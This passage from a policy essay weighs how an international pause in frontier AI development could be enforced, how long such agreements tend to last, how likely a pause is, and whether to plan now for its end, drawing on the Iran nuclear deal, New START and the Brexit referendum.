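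A secret project could copy published algorithms in the AI Futures Project's much more detailed model too. The ten-year estimate therefore applies to a pause that keeps algorithmic progress very slow. If a pause capped training but didn't restrict research, the same hidden chips could become dangerous much sooner.

In Plan A, the open projects keep advancing until 2035, and Kokotajlo expects a secret project to fall behind them. During a complete halt, nobody else would be advancing, so even a fairly small hidden stock of chips might eventually give its owner an important advantage. A government that wanted a complete halt would therefore need to find more of the chips, or be more confident that it could stop research.

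### Would anyone punish a violation?

Inspections help only if they continue and governments act on the violations they find. Scher and colleagues would use sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disruption of the forbidden project. Plan A instead depends on what the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction". As Davidson describes it, American data centres would be in a place such as Mongolia, within China's reach, and their chips would run only while China kept sending coded messages allowing them to. Chinese data centres would be in Canada on the same terms. If either side broke the deal, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the data centres within its reach.

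Davidson doubts this would work in practice. By 2033 a dangerous project might take only two weeks, so a few days of uncertainty about the evidence could matter a lot. After more countries had caught up, a government might also have to rely on a rival to destroy data centres it couldn't reach itself.

He worries most about whether leaders would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence discourages an attack because the victim would retaliate. With data centres, fear of retaliation could discourage the punishment, since a government that destroyed its rival's chips would expect to lose its own. To keep the rival from quickly rebuilding, it would also have to destroy the rival's factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. A president who had inherited the deal from a predecessor might well decide to race instead.

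As a possible fix, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval once the overhang is large enough. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could destroy most of the economy before anyone could question it. A government that doubted its own resolve would probably do better to keep the overhang small.

### Setting limits by breakout time

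*Breakout time* is how long a party that abandons a pause would need to build what the pause forbids. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited the country's centrifuges and enriched uranium to lengthen its breakout time. Iran would need at least a year, instead of two or three months, to produce enough material for a bomb, which would give other governments time to respond.

Under a proposal from September 2026, governments would set the limits of an AI pause in the same way. They would estimate how long a skilled and well-funded team, starting from the best permitted model, would need to build AI that could improve itself without human help or enable an attack with biological weapons. They would then set the limits so that this would take at least two to three years, which leaves a large margin for error. If governments aimed for three years and the true figure was one, they could probably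 still react in time, but they might not if they aimed for one year and the true figure was four months.

This standard can rule out models that are fairly harmless in themselves. Unlike enriched uranium, AI models help to build their successors, so the last fifth of the work may go faster than the fifth before it. Under the proposal, governments could offset a stronger permitted model by allowing fewer chips. If a better method leaked, they would lower the permitted capability or the number of chips that anyone could hold. Unlike a fixed cap, these limits would keep up with technical progress.

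Breakout time is much harder to estimate for AI than for nuclear weapons. Inspectors can weigh uranium and count centrifuges, then calculate how long it would take to produce enough material for a bomb. For AI, somebody has to forecast the pace of research. The proposal assumes that fully self-improving AI was one or two years away in September 2026, and that the best openly available models were six to eight months behind the leading ones. Nobody can recall an open model after other people have copied it, so even if governments deleted every stronger model, they would add only six to eight months, for a total of about 18 to 32 months at the existing pace. To be confident of reaching three years, they would also need strict limits on chips.

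Breakout time also depends on who breaks out. A secret project with 1.5% of the chips might need more than ten years, while a country that left openly could use all its chips. By Davidson's figures, Plan A's breakout time for open withdrawal could be two weeks by 2033. Governments that set their limits by breakout time could not let data centres grow that fast unless they were confident they could destroy the data centres.

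### How long do such agreements last?

The Iran deal achieved a long breakout time but did not last. It took effect in January 2016, and President Donald Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. Iran kept to the main limits for about another year and then exceeded them step by step. Within a few years its breakout time had fallen to weeks. The deal had given governments time to react, as its designers intended, but those governments failed to negotiate a replacement.

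Treaties between the United States and Russia lasted much longer. START took effect in 1994 and expired in 2009. New START replaced it in February 2011, after a gap of about fourteen months, and lasted until February 2026. It ended partly because its terms allowed only one extension of up to five years, which both governments had used in 2021. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty therefore limited nuclear weapons without inspections for more than a third of its life. Members of an AI pause should be quick to notice if inspections stop, even for a good reason, and should agree in advance when inspections must restart.

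These examples suggest that a pause could last anywhere from two years to about thirty, which is too wide a range to plan around. An agreement's terms probably matter more than the average lifespan. New START let each side keep 1,550 deployed warheads, so neither had to give up its nuclear deterrent. The Iran deal traded nuclear limits for relief from sanctions, which a new American president could reimpose. An AI pause would require rivals to forgo their most valuable new technology. If it also offered them something, such as access to existing models or a share of the profits, it would be safer to make that benefit hard for one government to cancel.

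Members could also require a government to give notice before it leaves, as New START did with a three-month period. When breakout time is long, notice lets the others negotiate before the departing country builds anything dangerous, but it is nearly useless when breakout time is two weeks.

The outcome would also depend on which country left. If a smaller member withdrew, the others could cut off its supply of chips and continue the pause. If the United States or China withdrew, the pause would probably end, and the other country would need a plan for development without an agreement.

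### Plan B

Plan B in *AI 2040* is written for an American government that wants to slow down but can't get a deal. Lifland recommends it as the last step, to be taken if an American pause and talks with China fail. The United States would then resume AI development slowly and try to hold China back. The overall goal would still be to stop anyone from building AI that threatens human survival until developers know with high confidence how to make it safe.

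The United States could slow down only as much as its lead over China allowed. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause. If that is still roughly right, six months of unsuccessful talks would use up the whole lead, leaving no time for a slow resumption. Lifland's plan therefore needs a deadline for the talks, or at least regular checks on how much of the lead remains. But a Chinese government that knew about the deadline could wait for it to pass.

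A slow resumption might include the waiting periods that Amodei has proposed, during which a company can't use a new model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every model improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic has committed to trying, would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if the company kept it up. Lifland stresses that all these figures are very uncertain.

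If the lead was six months and China didn't slow down, the longer waiting period would use about a third of the lead by the first milestone and more than half by the second. The extra time might let developers catch some serious mistakes. But Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, so by his standard Plan B can't make superintelligence safe unless it also slows China considerably.

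Measures against China could also make a later agreement harder to reach. Tighter export controls on chips might preserve the American lead, but they would give Chinese leaders another reason to distrust an American offer. Before adopting such measures, American officials could decide which ones they would drop in return for inspections, and tell China.

Plan B is also much better suited to failed negotiations than to the collapse of a years-old deal. According to Forethought, the United States would hold about 80% of the world's AI computing power before Plan A and China about 8%. By 2040 the shares would be 35% and 20%, and China would have access to the same published research. If both sides destroyed their data centres, the chips they had kept in storage would restore the earlier ratio of about ten to one, but China would still know the new methods. If neither side destroyed its data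 centres, the United States would have only a small lead, which would leave it little time for caution.

If the pause collapsed in the late 2030s, governments would need a more modest agreement to fall back on. They could, for instance, drop the ceiling on capabilities but leave inspectors in the data centres and keep reporting their largest training runs, so that each side could at least see how fast the other was moving.

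## Is such planning premature while a pause is uncertain?

Nobody has signed an agreement to pause, so critics can reasonably ask whether anyone should already be planning for, for example, the collapse of a pause in the late 2030s. There are good general reasons to prepare early, including that monitoring equipment takes years to build. But these reasons matter little if a pause is very unlikely or if nobody can foresee what it would look like. Some people who want a pause also believe that discussing its aftermath makes a pause harder to achieve.

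### How likely is a pause?

In early December 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government was asking for a pause. According to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), President Donald Trump told reporters on 26 September that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", and likened fears about AI to what he calls hoaxes, such as climate change. He also said he would rather not work with China on the technology because America was far ahead. Garekar (2026) reported that month, in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, that Congress was divided and had done little, and that major legislation or global cooperation looked unlikely before a serious incident.

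On 19 November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that his government opposed any form of "globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* has "robust" instead of "globalist". The difference matters because a president who objects only to global rules could still accept strict national ones. Trump also said in the speech that people must be very careful in managing AI's "bad elements", and in September his government had agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. So he accepts that there is some danger, but he has shown no interest in stopping development because of it.

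The Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, wants more international cooperation on AI, but the kind he proposes does not lead towards a pause. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he has urged countries to adopt open-source AI, offered to help developing nations build their own systems, and proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. If this policy succeeded, a later pause would be harder to enforce, because open models are hard to withdraw.

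China also reacted badly to the slowdown that Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed in September. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi and quotes the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, as calling the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. This account is second-hand, and Amodei wanted to keep export controls on China, so it is weak evidence of how Chinese leaders would respond to an offer that bound both countries equally. No such offer had been made. Business Standard also reports that, just before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

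*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) covered Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, as a sequel to his September call for a slowdown. But Amodei repeats in the essay that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. So even the industry's best-known opponent of a pause has named a condition under which his own company would call one, and it would then have to decide what to do next.

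The AI Futures Project replied the following day. Lifland objected that Amodei seemed to think a domestic slowdown could make the risks very small. Lifland thought that would probably require an international agreement, because the American lead over China is too short. On 2 December, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) was much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who ought to stop the car. Now he thought Amodei was offering to slow down to about 85, since Anthropic's 14-day waits would add up to only 84 days over six generations of models.

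Published estimates of the chance of a pause vary, partly because they concern different events. One Metaculus question concerns an agreement between the United States and China to limit frontier AI. Another, *will a new international organization focused on AI safety be established*, concerns a much weaker step, and a third, *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), would count a treaty that only monitored AI. Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* has the strictest conditions. The ban must have real enforcement, and its members must include the United States, China, the European Union and Britain, or a smaller coalition that commits to enforcing the ban on everyone else. It is also the weakest source, since only a handful of people have bet on it, with play money. Rodriguez and Cox also report Plan A's estimate for its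 own proposal.

| Event | Chance | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| New AI safety body with at least three G7 members, before 2029 | 35% | Metaculus, July 2026 |
| US–China agreement to limit frontier AI, before 2029 | 9% | Metaculus, June 2026 |
| US and China both in any treaty that controls or monitors AI | 19% by 2030, 30% by 2035, 40% by 2040 | Metaculus, July 2025 |
| Enforced international moratorium, by the end of 2033 | 23% | Manifold, March 2026 |
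| Plan A or something like it | 5–20% | Rodriguez and Cox, July 2026 |

These estimates are closer than they look. If the 9% estimate for before 2029 came from a constant chance of about 3.6% a year, the chance by the end of 2033 would be about 24%, almost the same as Manifold's figure. The match is partly coincidence, because Manifold's question requires much more than an agreement. All the estimates predate September, when the heads of several AI companies endorsed a slowdown and Trump rejected it. A planner could reasonably assume a 5% to 25% chance of a collective pause by the early 2030s.

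Forecasts of a pause can quickly go out of date. In June 2025, Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) gave a 2.5% chance that one of the three companies would halt all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons before 2026. None did. But in September 2026 OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, and by 10 October traders on the betting site Polymarket put the chance that Anthropic would pause training by the end of the month at 40%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). One company stopping for a few days is much less significant than rival governments stopping for years. Still, anyone who had dismissed company pauses in June 2025 as too unlikely to plan for would have been unprepared for one about fifteen months later.

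### What a small chance can justify

People insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen, because the loss would be large and the premium is small. The same reasoning gives a simple rule for planning. It pays if

p × q × B > C

where p is the chance of a pause, q is the chance that decision-makers use the plan if a pause happens, B is the benefit if they do, and C is the cost of making the plan.

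All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that the plan costs $5 million, enough to employ ten specialists for two years at $250,000 a year each, and that officials would have a one-in-five chance of using it if a pause happened (q = 0.2). If using it would be worth $1 billion, planning breaks even when the probability of a pause, p, is $5 million ÷ (0.2 × $1 billion), or 2.5%. If using it would be worth only $100 million, the break-even probability rises to 25%.

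At Metaculus' 9%, the plan in the first case has an expected value of $18 million and is clearly worth its $5 million cost. In the second, it has an expected value of $1.8 million and loses money. The objection that a pause is unlikely is therefore incomplete, because the plan's value also depends on what it would achieve. A benefit of $1 billion isn't absurdly high. If a pause cost the world economy $10 billion a month, a plan that shortened it by three days without adding any risk would be worth that much, and one that prevented a reckless restart could be worth far more. But someone who expects officials to manage just as well without a plan should put B close to zero.

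Planners are probably most tempted to exaggerate q. If plans for a pause had the same success rate as Milton Friedman's list of unjustified government activities, one in fourteen, the break-even chance would rise from 2.5% to 7% in the first case and from 25% to 70% in the second. The comparison is rough because Friedman wasn't writing for one particular emergency, but it is a useful warning to small institutes that expect a president to adopt their work.

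The formula also leaves out the possibility that officials might use a plan even if no pause ever comes. Amodei wants laws that require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and that let government block a dangerous model. Whoever enforced these laws would need to know what evidence justifies letting a company proceed, which is also the main question at the end of a pause. Metaculus forecasters thought a new safety body was about four times as likely as an agreement to limit AI. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 40% chance of a formal slowdown without a pause, and that officials would then be half as likely to use the plan as they would be after a pause. In the $100 million case, this adds $4 million (0.4 × 0.1 × $100 million) to the $1.8 million, and the plan just about pays for itself.

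### Will the plans be out of date?

Nobody knows what would trigger a pause, which countries would join or how capable AI would be by then. A plan that depends on such details could become worthless before anyone needed it. For example, a planner who had estimated in October how much computing power Chinese companies could rent in Malaysia or Brazil would have had to redo the work within weeks because of the American chip rule of November.

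If a plan's chance of being useful, q, falls by 30% each year, it drops from 0.2 to about 0.07 after three years, and the break-even chance in the $1 billion case rises from 2.5% to 7.3%. This loss is serious but does not rule out planning early, and planners can reduce it by revising the plan. The groups that began planning for peace in 1939 had to change course twice but still produced papers that officials used.

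The form of an agreement may be as hard to predict as its content. In his interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo doubts that two governments would sign a big treaty and then go home. He expects something more like the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War, with hundreds of officials on each side constantly in touch. The two countries had been practically enemies before that, and the Soviet Union spied on the American atomic bomb project the whole time they were cooperating. If he is right, a polished treaty would be less useful than officials who had already worked through the difficult cases and could do so again with new facts.

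This answers the objection only for planning that trains people or settles procedures, not for a long document full of dates, thresholds and dollar amounts that nobody intends to update.

### Putting out the fire first

Some people who want to stop AI would postpone these questions until after it has stopped. One of them compares the situation to a burning house, whose owner should put out the fire, check that nothing is still smouldering, look at the damage and find the cause before deciding whether to turn the stove back on.

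The comparison is a good answer to people who refuse to consider a halt until every question about what follows is settled. A person can know that a danger is urgent without knowing what to do afterwards. Even MIRI's researchers, who favour a very long halt, think most questions about it can wait until a short pause has begun.

A pause, however, differs from putting out a house fire because it would last only as long as rival governments kept choosing it, while companies lobbied them to resume development. Whoever imposed it would have to defend it from the first week. People also prepare for fires more thoroughly than for most disasters. Fire brigades train, architects add exits, and owners buy insurance before anything burns, though none of them designs the new kitchen in advance. The analogy therefore supports preparing for the days just after the emergency and leaving larger choices for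 later, which is fairly close to MIRI's position.

The person who drew the comparison also has a better argument. People disagree deeply about the role of AI in society, everyone should have a say in it, and the public will need time to learn enough about the subject. If a few specialists wrote a detailed vision beforehand, it could close off public discussion. This is a good reason not to settle in advance what AI is for. But somebody would still have to plan the discussion itself, including how to organise it, who takes part and what happens if it ends without agreement. He has also begun to propose parts of a vision himself, such as a right to speak to a human being when dealing with a large organisation.

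He would, however, take the aftermath more seriously if uncertainty about it were preventing a pause. Legislators, investors and patients will certainly ask what comes after a halt, so this exception may apply to much of the problem.

### Would talk of the aftermath divide supporters?

A detailed plan could drive away some supporters of a pause, because people want a pause for different reasons. Scher and colleagues list human extinction, geopolitical instability and misuse by malicious actors as separate dangers, and a government could sign their treaty because of any one of them.

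The campaign to take Britain out of the European Union faced the same problem before the 2016 referendum. Dominic Cummings, who later ran the main Leave campaign, argued in 2015 that eurosceptics had been divided over basic questions for years, were unlikely to unite around one exit plan, and had much to gain by avoiding the subject. They did avoid it, so people who wanted freer trade and people who wanted more protection from trade could both vote Leave. Leave won, but the winners had not agreed on what leaving meant, and Parliament argued about it for more than three years.

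So the objection is right about how campaigns win, at least in that case, but it is less convincing as advice to anyone who cares what happens after the victory. Others disagree about campaign tactics, arguing that "stop AI" has limited appeal because it offers only a slower decline, and that voters respond better to a future they would like. There is no good evidence to settle which effect would be larger for AI.

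A plan's effect on the chance of a pause could matter more than anything else in the calculation. Suppose, for illustration, that a pause would be worth $100 billion to the world. A plan that raised or lowered the chance of a pause by 0.01 percentage points would then do $10 million of good or harm before anyone used it, which is twice what it cost to write.

However, a campaign can keep its message to one demand while a separate group, such as a finance ministry, a university or an inspection agency, plans for the aftermath. Planners can also set out several ways for a pause to end without choosing one, although opponents could still quote the least popular option as if the whole movement had endorsed it.

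### The best people have other work

Few people understand both advanced AI and international agreements, and those who do could be testing models or advising legislators instead of planning for the time after a pause. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo wants hardware specialists to build and test verification devices. He wants policy specialists to pursue smaller measures that don't depend on a treaty, such as tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, or requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power for customers and only 20% for research. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

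The cost of a plan should therefore include whatever these people would otherwise have achieved. If their usual work is worth three times their pay, the cost of the $5 million plan rises to $15 million, and the break-even chances triple to 7.5% and 75%. For a team of leading alignment researchers, that would often be a good reason not to work on the plan.

But planning for the end of a pause also needs lawyers who can draft a clause that expires, economists who can estimate the cost of a delay, and people who have inspected weapons factories or run drug trials. Most of them aren't currently working on AI. A well-run project would need an alignment researcher for only a few days, to check its technical assumptions. Some of Kokotajlo's other tasks also contribute directly to this work, since governments could use the same verification devices to run a pause and to lift it in stages.

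### Does a plan make a pause look more acceptable, or more certain?

An opponent of a pause might object that a detailed plan makes the idea respectable. If a pause would let an authoritarian government take the lead in AI, as Amodei fears, then making people comfortable with one is harmful. This view is consistent, but it is an objection to pauses and has little to do with whether planning is premature. Governments plan for wars and epidemics they are trying to avoid. An opponent should also want any pause that does happen to end properly, and might care more than a supporter about having the terms ready.

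For supporters, the risk is that detailed planning can make a pause seem more likely than it is. Philip Tetlock found that experts who worked through detailed scenarios overestimated how likely the events in them were. Someone who has spent a year on the inspection schedule for 2033 may forget that the pause itself has perhaps a one-in-ten chance of happening. Companies could also become complacent and push closer to a dangerous level of capability, believing that a well-prepared stop is available if they need it.

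Planners can limit this by stating the odds openly, with a date, as Kokotajlo does. He gives Plan A a 5–20% chance and puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt it. He compares the plan to "playing Russian roulette with everyone", though he thinks every alternative is worse. Overall, he expects that people won't solve the problems of AI in time. People who read these estimates are unlikely to mistake Plan A for a promise, but many more people will come across the scenario than the interview.

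A vague promise to stop probably encourages complacency more than a detailed one does. Anthropic's statement that it would stop if it lost confidence in safe AI may reassure people without committing the company to much. If Anthropic published what evidence would lead it to stop, who would judge that evidence and what the company would do in the following month, outsiders could at least check whether the promise was real.

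### When is it safe to wait?

Planners who wait will know which countries have joined the pause and what caused it, and they avoid wasted work if no pause comes. But waiting does little harm only if the *warning time*, the time between clear signs of a pause and the moment somebody needs the plan, is longer than the time it takes to prepare.

In the invented example, with a 9% chance of a pause and a benefit of $1 billion, preparing now is worth $13 million after costs. Planners could instead wait and spend the $5 million only once a pause is clearly coming. If preparation takes a year and they get a year's warning, waiting is worth more, about $17.6 million (0.09 × ($200 million − $5 million)). If they get three months' warning, and a plan that is a quarter finished brings a quarter of the $200 million, waiting is worth only about $4 million. In this example, waiting beats preparing now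 only if a late start would still secure about three-quarters of the $200 million. If the benefit were $100 million instead of $1 billion, waiting would be better with either amount of warning, because preparing now would lose money.

A pause could easily begin with little warning. If Garekar is right that governments are unlikely to act before a major incident, a pause might begin within weeks of one. Metaculus' forecasters also list AI-related disasters among the things that could force countries to cooperate. OpenAI's pause in September followed within days of the incident that prompted it. There would be more notice of a treaty, which the United States and China would have to negotiate, or of a bill that had to pass both houses of Congress. Some decisions could also wait until after a pause began. Officials would need rules on exemptions in the first week, but might have a year or more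 to agree on how to test a model before they raised the limit.

### Britain's referendum of 2016

The British government had much more warning before the referendum on the European Union, and still didn't prepare for a vote to leave. David Cameron's Conservatives won the general election of May 2015 after promising a referendum, so ministers knew 13 months ahead that one was coming. Parliament then passed a law requiring it by the end of 2017, and in February 2016 Cameron set the date for 23 June, four months away. In the final week, betting odds implied very roughly a one-in-four chance that voters would choose to leave.

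The government, which was campaigning to remain, decided not to instruct the main departments to plan for a Leave vote. The Treasury published long studies of the economic damage that leaving would cause, but these were forecasts for voters and gave civil servants no guidance on what to do if Leave won. A common explanation is that ministers feared any plan would leak and make leaving look manageable, and therefore more acceptable.

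Leave won by 52% to 48%, and Cameron announced his resignation within hours. The Bank of England had prepared, so its governor could say that same morning that it was ready to provide more than £250 billion in extra funds to keep the financial system working. Most of the government had no comparable plans. Britain had left its trade negotiations to Brussels for more than forty years and had very few experienced negotiators. Theresa May, the next prime minister, had to create a new department to manage the withdrawal, and didn't give the EU formal notice until the end of March 2017, nine months after the vote.

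In July 2016 the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee called the decision not to plan "gross negligence" that had made the new government's task substantially harder. The following April, the committee of MPs that oversees public administration recommended that civil servants prepare for both outcomes of any future referendum.

The decision not to plan for a Leave vote was poor even on the odds at the time. With a one-in-four chance of an event that would affect almost every department, a few million pounds of planning needed only a very modest benefit to be worth the cost. The committees did have the benefit of hindsight, and few people would have complained about missing plans if Remain had won. Not all of the nine months was preparation time, since it included a leadership contest and a Supreme Court case. Civil servants also could not have settled the biggest question, which was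 what kind of relationship with Europe the voters wanted.

The case for planning the end of an AI pause is in one respect weaker than the case for planning for a Leave vote was, because a pause by 2029 looks less than half as likely. But the referendum had a known date, so ministers could have put off planning until they had just enough months left to prepare. Nobody can time the work that way for a pause that might follow an incident next month or in 2031, or might never happen, and this makes the case for planning now stronger.
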